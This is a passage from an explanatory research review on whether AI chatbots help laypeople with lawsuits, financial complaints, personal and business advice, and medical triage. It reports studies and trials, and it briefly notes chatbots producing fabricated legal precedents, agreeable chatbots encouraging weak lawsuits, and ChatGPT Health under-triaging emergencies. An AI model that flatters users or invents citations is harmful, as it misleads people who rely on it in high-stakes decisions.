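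Some complaints written before ChatGPT also pass this threshold, so the useful figure is the increase. The share that passed rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. The share of complaints flagged also closely tracked the number of ChatGPT users, but any two quantities that grow steadily over the same eleven quarters will correlate. The three clues increasingly appeared together, which is more convincing evidence. The share of freely written complaints high on all three rose from 2.08% to 8.31%.

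The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints that people wrote freely after ChatGPT's release.

| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

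The flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed them more often and earlier. The difference in wins is not significant, so the study offers no evidence that AI helps people win. But the percentages correspond to only about 3 wins in 47 judgments and 28 in 333, so the study would probably have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

A citation count can't show whether the cited cases exist or support the claim. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports more than a dozen lawsuits against employers in which judges warned or punished self-represented workers for AI-generated briefs with fake or misstated precedents. Even genuine citations may not help much in a complaint, because federal courts expect it to state facts that make the claim plausible. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are better at producing formal legal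 prose than at giving an account of what happened to a particular person.

### Why the records can't show what AI caused

Cohen-Sasson didn't observe anyone using a chatbot. Some flagged plaintiffs will have written every word themselves, and some unflagged ones will have used AI for research, translation or light editing. A harder problem, which even a perfect detector wouldn't solve, is that AI may change who sues as well as how well they write.

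Some invented numbers show how AI could help people and still raise the dismissal rate. Suppose that 100 people would sue without AI and that courts would dismiss 54 of their cases. With AI, the same people write better complaints and courts dismiss only 50. AI also makes it possible for another 50 people to sue, mostly with weaker cases, and courts dismiss 42 of those. The dismissal rate is now

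(50 + 42) ÷ 150 ≈ 61%

AI prevented the dismissal of four of the original cases, and eight of the new plaintiffs also avoided dismissal, but the overall dismissal rate is higher than before. The real figures would look much the same if AI had instead made everyone's complaints worse.

Cohen-Sasson thinks weaker cases are part of the explanation, and says in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that the work of drafting a complaint and a lawyer's warning that the case was poor used to stop them. A chatbot removes the drafting work and, if it tends to agree with its user, may encourage the user to file when a lawyer would have warned against it.

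Timing could also exaggerate the difference. The outcome figures cover only cases that have ended, and flagged complaints are probably newer on average because they became more common over time. Suppose courts dismiss half of cases after four months and the other half settle after eighteen. Among cases filed a year ago, all that have ended will be dismissals. Newer cases can therefore look worse just because better outcomes take longer.

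*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. It counts only outcomes reached within 180 days of filing, and leaves out cases too recent to have had that long. Among self-represented cases that ended in that window, dismissals rose from about 60% before ChatGPT to 63% after it, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and losses fell from 19% to 13%. Wins stayed below 1%. These figures include many cases written without AI, so outcomes could have changed for the people who used it without that showing in the totals. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the new cases are much weaker than the old ones.

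Shah and Levy don't claim that AI caused the rise in filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that they still give AI too much weight as an explanation and neglect others, such as household debt and cuts to the federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. Debt explains little of this rise, because people who fall behind on payments usually get sued rather than sue, and almost all the growth is among plaintiffs. Shah and Levy count 39,167 cases with a self-represented plaintiff in 2025, about twice the earlier average, while the number with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Cuts to enforcement are a better fit for 2025, when filings grew fastest, but self-represented filings had already reached 31,478 in 2024, well above the earlier average of 23,210.

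The Georgetown response also expresses doubt that software can recognise AI writing, particularly in legal documents. Shah and Levy partly address this by checking the detector they used. It flagged only 1 of 800 federal complaints filed from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms seem to be rare in this kind of text. It flagged 18% of those filed in early 2026, which shows that AI text is now common in federal complaints. But that sample includes complaints written by lawyers, so it doesn't show how much of the AI text comes from self-represented people.

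### Questions that a lawyer has already prepared

These outcomes would all be hard to predict from a legal benchmark. Lou and Shin argue that such benchmarks test legal reasoning, the application of law to a well-formed question, but leave out what they call lawyering. A lawyer picks out the facts that matter from a long and possibly angry story and works out what stage the dispute has reached. An expert has already done this work before the model receives a benchmark question.

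One view is that a benchmark score is an upper bound on how well a model will do, while access to justice depends on a lower bound that nobody measures. Progress could also widen the gap between these bounds. If new models improve mainly on clear questions, people with lawyers would gain most, and many self-represented litigants face opponents who have lawyers.

Lou and Shin tested the idea on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. They used three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. In one test, they added a typo to every second, third or fourth word, so that one instruction began "lease select ll statements taht do nt apply". In another, they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. In a third, they scattered such sentences through the question.

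Accuracy generally fell on messy questions, and the ranking of the three models changed. A model that did better on clean questions could do worse on messy ones, so benchmark scores may mislead someone choosing a model for the public. But more typos didn't always mean lower accuracy, and with only 100 questions, a few different answers could reorder models with similar scores. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point for discussion and draw no firm conclusions.

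The models were small and are now old, and stronger ones may cope much better with typos. The noise was also artificial. Few people misspell every second word, and someone describing an eviction is more likely to digress about the landlord's character than about scenery. Lou and Shin chose scenery because it is easy to ignore, and they expect realistic digressions to do more damage. More importantly, every altered question still contained all the facts, so the experiment didn't test omission, which is probably the most serious fault in what laypeople write.

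In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 students had two minutes to read the facts of real Chinese civil cases, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important. The other eight wrote almost as much but included only 68.1%. The groups were tiny. People also remember their own disputes better than a page they have just read, though they still may not know which details matter.

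Zhang and colleagues built complete and incomplete versions of consultations about 432 court judgments and asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to predict the verdicts. When the account was incomplete, the models could first question a simulated client, but their predictions were still 23.84% worse on average than when it was complete. In a separate test that required the models to ask for missing details, even the best model, Claude Opus 5, asked the client a relevant, answerable question in only 74% of cases.

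### What people actually ask

Many people ask legal questions without describing their case. Frank Bold, a Czech group that runs a law firm and a non-profit legal advice centre, let the public ask GPT-4 questions through its website from May to July 2023. Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, analysed 3,847 queries from 1,252 users. Half were no longer than 117 characters, roughly one sentence. Some were a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce". A few people pasted in whole documents or email exchanges, and the longest query ran to 8,499 characters.

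About 70% of the queries contained no facts about the person's situation. About 65% asked for information about the law, such as what an easement is or which authority to contact, and 35% asked what to do. People who wanted advice often asked about likely costs or their chances of winning, which depend on how particular courts work. Only 129 queries described a situation and asked for advice without specifying the form of the answer, as a client might with a lawyer.

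A model can explain what an easement is without knowing anything about the person asking. A missing fact becomes a problem when it makes that person an exception to the general answer, and they may not know to mention it.

The website's design probably influenced these figures. It had a single text box, gave one answer and allowed no follow-up, which encourages people to type as they would into a search engine. GPT-4o sorted the queries into categories and nobody checked the results, so the percentages are approximate. The users had heard about the service through Frank Bold's mailing lists or the media, so they may not resemble other people with legal problems.

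More recent conversations show a wider range of uses. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes chats that 77 people shared about their own disputes in the British survey by JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab. Many wanted help writing, such as a complaint letter or a less confrontational email. One pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Another asked whether it was acceptable that their solicitor had checked a building's height on Google Maps. People also asked for reassurance, including one who was scared about going to court and wanted to know what would happen there. Participants chose which chats to share, so the most private or embarrassing ones may be missing.

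Legal benchmarks test little of what people without lawyers use AI for. A letter to a landlord has no standard answer key, and its value depends partly on whether the landlord replies. Chatbot companies have also become more willing to help with such requests. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's principles for its chatbot, Claude. Under the 2023 version, Claude was supposed to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, Anthropic likens Claude to a brilliant friend who has a lawyer's knowledge and speaks frankly.

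### What randomised trials have measured

A trial that gives AI to randomly chosen people can separate its effect from differences between those who choose to use it and those who don't, which court records can't do. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, who could appeal against their property tax. Access to an AI chatbot raised the share who filed an appeal from 41.4% to 50.5%, nearly twice the increase produced by a mailed guide in an earlier experiment.

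This is good evidence that a chatbot can get people to use a legal procedure they would not otherwise have used. But a higher filing rate doesn't show that the extra appeals succeeded, and a tax appeal is simpler than most lawsuits. The effect was also smaller among people with less education, owners of cheaper homes and members of minorities.

In a much smaller experiment, *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 people without legal training understood Chinese court judgments. They read judgments both as ordinary PDFs and with an AI tool that laid out the case and linked its explanations to the original text. With the tool, they finished faster, found the work easier and felt they understood the decision better, but their scores on comprehension questions didn't reliably differ. With only 16 people, a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed.

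Most other trials of AI on legal tasks have used law students. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, Daniel Schwarcz, Amy Monahan and Jon Choi trained 60 students to use GPT-4, then asked each to write a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. Each student used GPT-4 for two of the four tasks, and the researchers marked the work without knowing which pieces had been written with it. The students worked faster when they used GPT-4.

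Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reports that law students who got lower marks without AI improved most when they used it to draft a contract. This doesn't show that laypeople, who know even less law, would gain more still. Some of those students probably did unusually badly on the first task and would have done better on the next one anyway. Even the weakest law student also knows what a contract needs to contain, which a layperson may not.

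In a larger experiment, *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students AI-generated summaries of legal complaints or had AI highlight the important passages, and measured how efficiently the students worked. In both experiments, the researchers chose the task and supplied the material. Because these trials assigned the AI at random, they can show whether it helps someone with legal training draft or read a document. They can't show whether a tenant would know which document to file, mention the date on the eviction notice, or notice that a case the chatbot cited doesn't exist.

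### Would these people otherwise have no help?

Supporters of legal AI argue that it should be compared with no help at all. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Scaling justice* (2026) points out that the legal system has long assumed most people with civil problems will manage without meaningful help, though it adds that technology alone can't fix this. In about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year, at least one side has no lawyer. Sateesh Nori, a legal aid lawyer, says in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* that even with a 2017 law guaranteeing free representation, up to half of the New York tenants it affects still come to court alone.

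On this view, a dismissal rate of 61% is the wrong measure, because people who would otherwise never have sued lose little chance of winning if their cases are dismissed, and some of them will get something. Shah and Levy's figures support this. Settlements reached within 180 days rose from about 390 per quarter to more than 900, mainly because there were more cases. Not every settlement is a good one, but some of these people presumably got money or another remedy they would not otherwise have had. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard by a court can matter to people even when they lose.

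Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and organisations to sue four universities that had rejected his son, but none would take the cases. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI and have since partly defeated an attempt to have one of them dismissed.

But filing a federal case costs $405 and creates work for the other side and the court. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more court filings, orders and other entries in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse that a woman suing his client filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he believes AI helped to write. The court threw out her case, but he thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

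It is unclear how often AI replaces a lawyer. JUSTICE found that only 6% of people who had used a chatbot for a legal dispute relied on it alone. Chatbot users consulted 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have used an advice charity or helpline. Most of them, then, would still have had other help without the chatbot. The survey can't establish whether they skipped the solicitor because they had a chatbot or turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a solicitor.

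The people with the fewest alternatives also don't seem to be the main users. Besides being younger, chatbot users in the British survey were more likely than other people with disputes to be male and employed. In US federal courts, the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had the filing fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. That doesn't mean that fewer poor people sued. Applied to the average number of cases per quarter, those shares give

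4,152 × 0.423 ≈ 1,760 before, and 6,423 × 0.359 ≈ 2,310 after

which is an increase of about 30%. People who could pay increased their filings faster, much as better-off homeowners gained more from the chatbot in Dallas.

The optimists' case is probably strongest where people lose because they never respond. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that in Los Angeles County in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords in eviction cases had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants. More than half the tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment. A tool that only gets tenants to respond, as the Dallas chatbot did, could make a real difference even if it didn't improve their arguments. Stanford researchers and the court are preparing trials of several tools, including one that asks litigants about their situation and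 directs them to legal help, and one that checks default judgments for legal errors before the court enters them.

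## In which kinds of advice does AI leave people better off?

A few studies have measured how AI advice affects practical results such as money, medical treatment and well-being. The clearest gain is in written complaints to financial companies. People who research political claims learn about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. Discussing a personal problem with a chatbot brought no lasting gain in well-being. An AI business adviser seems to have helped stronger firms but hurt weaker ones.

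### Personal problems

In a trial of personal advice by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, 2,302 people from across the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their own health, work or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone how they felt and whether they had followed any advice.

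Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same. They had advice to follow because GPT-4o gives it even when the subject is gardening or football. More than 60% of people followed advice even when an AI grader had rated it as consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires, including ones on mood, anxiety and depression, into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Symptoms of depression or anxiety got clearly worse for about 6% to 8% of people, whatever they had talked about.

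People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but the hobby group showed the same pattern, if anything more strongly. Without a control group, a developer could easily mistake this pattern for proof that the advice worked. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some may also have reported both because they thought that was what the researchers wanted to hear.

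Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than talking to a friend or to nobody. Well-being is also a broad measure, and someone who took good advice about a sore knee might be better off without scoring higher. The conversations were safer than ordinary ones because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one such reply.

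Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly improved well-being at follow-up, but only to the level of the hobby group. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a longer study of personalised advice, 992 people discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. Every group used AI, so this study also can't show whether the advice left people better off.

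Even when a trial finds an effect, it can be hard to say whether the effect is good. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Whether that left them better off depends on how good their plans were.

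People can also think highly of advice that doesn't change what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a real £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some people first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet people chose to give an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of these differences was significant.

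There is no correct amount to give, so this experiment measures influence, not benefit. But it is another example of how testing a model alone can mislead. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

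### Political facts

Political claims are easier to study because researchers can check whether people end up with true beliefs. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk et al., 2025), from another project at the AI Security Institute, reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK. In the main comparison, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again.

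Researching a topic made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones, whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. In the statistical model, research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this by only 0.02. The plausible range for that change was −0.09 to 0.13, so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible. Chatbot users also took less time, about 18 minutes for both topics compared with about 20 for the search group.

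A further 1,711 people used GPT-4o, either with its normal behaviour or with instructions to support whatever the person already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction measurably changed what people came to believe. This is surprising, since agreeable chatbots made people surer of wrong ideas in other experiments. It may have mattered that these participants had a specific topic to research and had just read the claims in question.

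Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google. The British comparison, like the Oxford trial's, is dated because search engines now often include AI summaries and newer chatbots can usually search the web.

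### Complaints to financial companies

Americans can complain about a bank or lender to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator that forwards the complaint to the company. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints filed between March 2015 and March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if detection software gave it a score of at least 99%. The share of complaints that met this threshold rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024.

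After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief in 49.3% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 39.9% of those that looked human-written. Relief can mean money or another remedy, such as correcting a record.

People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also used instrumental variables, which are factors that make people more likely to use AI but shouldn't affect the company's decision in any other way. They chose two features of the complainant's zip code: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Using these, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). If the method is sound, the two features shouldn't predict relief before ChatGPT existed, and they didn't in 624,588 earlier complaints.

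This check can't rule out other changes after ChatGPT's release. The main estimates also don't adjust for which company received the complaint, though they do adjust for the product, issue, state, month and content of the complaint. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, studied 176,942 complaints about bank accounts and found that the company was the strongest predictor of the response. Bank of America typically paid money in 30% to 50% of cases, and Capital One in fewer than 15%. If AI users happened to complain about more generous companies, that would account for part of the 6.9 points.

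Shin and colleagues avoided this problem in three experiments by having ChatGPT improve the writing of real complaints without changing the facts. Participants played the company's complaint handler and rated how likely they would be to offer money, from 1 to 7. Edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher among 301 members of the public and 0.32 higher among 303 people who had worked in finance. In the third experiment, which had 406 participants and used edited complaints no longer than the originals, the difference was 0.17.

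In a pilot study using the same scale, complaints that had won money in real life scored only 0.53 points higher than complaints that hadn't. The effect of better writing alone was therefore between a third and three-fifths as large as that gap. The raters may have been more generous because they weren't spending a company's money, but that applies to both versions of each complaint.

Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer" because people with poorer prospects seem more likely to use it, but that doesn't show that they gain more from it than others would. The advantage may also not last, because companies could start to discount polished writing once most complaints have it. Fewer than one in ten complaints looked AI-written when the data ended.

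### Running a small business

Business owners who ask for advice usually want to know what to do, which good writing alone can't tell them. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included restaurants, poultry farms and computer shops. Half of them could message a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp as often as they liked, and it answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the next two months and combined their reported revenues and profits into one index.

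On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary between businesses, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But the average hides a split that the researchers had planned in advance to look for. Businesses that had been in the better half before the trial gained 0.19, equivalent to about 15% more revenue or profit. Those in the weaker half lost 0.09, or nearly 10%. Since the halves are the same size, the average is

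(0.19 − 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.05

The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After correcting for testing several effects at once, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant. In the final version of the paper, they write only that stronger businesses "may have benefited".

Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions, got similar suggestions and were about equally likely to change something, but they differed in which suggestions they used. Weaker owners more often picked generic ones, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can cost more than they bring in. Stronger owners found changes that suited their business, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the research team's article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. One car-wash owner began selling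 cold sodas to waiting customers, and an internet café owner rented out gaming accessories.

This explanation is plausible but less certain than the split itself. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues instead proposed that weaker owners asked for help with harder problems, but they dropped that explanation after further analysis. Both explanations came from exploring the messages and survey answers after the results were in, and the trial didn't vary which suggestions people received.

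### Before a doctor's appointment

A Chinese hospital trial shows how a chatbot can change real decisions without making it clear who benefits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits and offered a random selection of patients a chatbot to use before seeing the doctor. Only 17% of those patients used it. Even so, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. If the whole effect came from the patients who used the chatbot, their prescription rate fell by about

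4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

The changes match the chatbot's advice. It attached a warning to about nine in ten mentions of antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a bad drug recommendation could get a company sued and an unnecessary test probably wouldn't.

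Total spending didn't change, and there was no sign that patients' health suffered in the short term. Doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, so some patients probably avoided drugs they didn't need, but others may have missed drugs they did need. In smaller surveys, patients who had been offered the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, but their doctors said these patients described their symptoms more clearly. The researchers don't conclude whether patients were better off overall, which is reasonable because they didn't measure whether each prescription or test was appropriate.

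### What separates success from failure?

These results might depend on whether the user already has the relevant facts, whether they can use the model's output without changing it, and whether they must choose among several options. The table shows a rough judgement for each case, including three from earlier in the report.

| Task | User has the facts | Output usable as it stands | User must choose | Result |
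|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial complaint | Yes | Yes | No | More relief than other complaints |
| Political claims | Few needed | Yes | Rarely | Same as search, better than no help |
| Test questions (ChatBench) | Yes, on screen | Usually | Rarely | Better than no help |
| Symptoms (Oxford trial) | Yes, on screen | Partly | Yes | No better than usual resources, or worse |
| Small business | Yes | No | Yes | No clear average effect, weaker firms lost |
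| Personal problem | Yes | No | Often | Same well-being as after a hobby chat |
| Federal lawsuit | Yes | Yes | No | More dismissals, cause unknown |

Whether AI advice helps may depend less on whether users have the facts than on whether someone else can supply a fact they leave out. A bank that receives a vague complaint can look up the account, while a court judges a lawsuit largely on what the plaintiff has written. That might be why AI-written complaints did well with banks and badly in court, though nobody has tested it. Users' own knowledge doesn't explain which results were good. The Kenyan owners knew their own shops, and the Oxford participants had the whole case in front of them, but neither group clearly gained, while people researching political claims did well and needed to know very little.

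A better explanation is whether people can use the output as it stands. A finished letter or a direct answer leaves little for the user to get wrong. The paper on the Kenyan trial similarly argues that in earlier studies of narrow tasks, such as drafting emails, the weakest workers gained most because they could use the text almost unchanged. The federal lawsuits don't fit this explanation, since a complaint drafted by AI is also ready to file. The Kenyan results also show that advice can be easy to use and still be bad. Cutting prices takes no skill, and it was one of the changes that weaker owners favoured, but a suggestion like that doesn't complete a task the way a finished letter does.

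The need to choose among options explains the split in Kenya and fits the Oxford trial, where people chose poorly among the chatbots' suggestions. But stronger owners in Kenya faced the same choices and probably gained, so choosing seems to do harm when the options differ a lot in quality and the user can't tell which are good. The need to choose explains the personal advice trial less well. People there had little trouble acting on the chatbot's suggestions, and those who acted on them gained no more than people who followed advice about a hobby.

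In most of these cases, output that completes the task also leaves the user nothing to choose, so the cases can't show which of the two matters more. A trial could separate the two effects by giving some business owners five suggestions and others only the one that best suited their business. If weaker owners did well with a single suggestion, choosing would be the problem. If they still lost money, the problem would be the advice itself or how they carried it out.

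The comparison group also explains some of the pattern. AI did well compared with people writing their own complaints or answering test questions unaided, but only matched or did worse than search engines. Kenya is the exception, because weaker businesses did worse with the AI adviser even though the alternative was close to no advice at all. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the business guide when describing what they had changed.

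## Can tests without human users predict how people will fare?

A trial with human users can take months to run and longer to publish, and by then the models it tested may be out of date. Developers and researchers therefore often test chatbots without human users, by sending them written cases, grading their replies against doctors' criteria, or having a language model play the user. These tests can reveal a chatbot's faults, but none has reliably predicted how well people do when they use it. Simulated users come closest, but only when the language model playing them has been trained on real people's conversations.

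### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its ChatGPT feature for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York began sending it written cases. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), reported that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

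They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results. They submitted each of the resulting 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Three physicians used published guidelines to decide how urgent each case was. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level of care as correct, and the main results come from these.

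| Correct advice | ChatGPT Health agreed | Advised less urgent care | Advised more urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies. These figures look like failure rates in the abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted, because it says the most dangerous failures were in "non-urgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". In 65% of the non-urgent cases, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor when the person could have stayed at home. It correctly advised staying at home in 65.6% of non-urgent cases when the prompt included test results or similar data, but in only 4.7% when it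 had just symptoms and history. The 4.7% figure is probably closer to ordinary use, because few people with a sore throat have laboratory results.

Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency department. The table contradicts this, because it chose a higher level of care for 21.9% of the "within 24–48 hours" cases, and the only higher level is the emergency department.

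The 52% figure for emergencies comes from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 attempts and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In each under-triaged case, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The asthma patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours, and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. Several replies played down the danger because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

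A reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, so the researchers added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 attempts right. Across all six scenarios, it under-triaged

33 ÷ (64 + 128) ≈ 17%

The 52% and 17% figures both depend on which cases the researchers chose, so neither is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The researchers tested 16 versions of each vignette, but as the reviewer pointed out, the changes rarely affected the advice, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 independent tests. The evidence is strong only for the narrower claim that ChatGPT Health repeatedly failed on one case of worsening asthma that didn't yet look critical.

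The test also revealed problems that don't depend on the emergency figure. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its usual advice 13.3% of the time when friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. A banner with a crisis line's number appeared in only 41 of 224 responses to patients with suicidal thoughts, and no more often for patients who had a method in mind than for those who didn't.

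OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations in ChatGPT usually go differently. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and had released it to only a limited number of users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health has about 40 million daily users, but that figure probably refers to ChatGPT as a whole.

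The prompts support OpenAI's objection. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer said the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write. The researchers did not test other wording, and replied that real patients give less complete information, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to perform better in real use.

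A chatbot can ask for missing information and may also be more cautious when it knows less, which weakens that argument. ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency of ketoacidosis from symptoms and history alone, but did so in 5 of 16 attempts when it also had laboratory results. For asthma, the extra data made little difference. However, people in the Oxford trial chose the right level of care less often than the models did alone, as Ramaswamy and colleagues would expect.

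### What the replication adds

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested whether the exam-like prompts had caused the failures. ChatGPT Health wasn't available to them in Australia, so they used GPT-5.2, two Claude models and two Gemini models. They had language models write 17 scenarios under a researcher's clinical direction, then reword them as messages a patient might send.

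Accuracy was 63.6% under the exam rules and 70.1% when the models got patient-style messages and could reply freely, a gain of 6.4 points (calculated before rounding). Both figures seem to come from the same patient-style rewrites. If so, the gain came from dropping the rules, and the experiment doesn't show that plainer wording helps.

In the asthma case, the answer format made a large difference for three models. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. The Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

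But the format probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT Health failed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 the original prompts for the asthma case without test data, including the instruction to choose a letter. It chose emergency care in all 16 versions, while ChatGPT Health had done so in only one. The Mount Sinai team's log lists a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, as the model behind ChatGPT Health, so a weaker model is at least as plausible an explanation as the format. Claude Opus 4.6, however, was right every time on the rewritten asthma case but chose emergency care for only 7 of the 16 original prompts.

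The replication shows that small changes to a prompt can turn a pass into a failure, or the reverse, and that the direction depends on the model. This is a good reason not to treat 52% as the product's error rate. It doesn't show that the product was safe, because the researchers never tested the product, and even with patient-style messages the models were wrong about 30% of the time. Two language models marked the free-form replies, though they agreed with each other 94.7% of the time.

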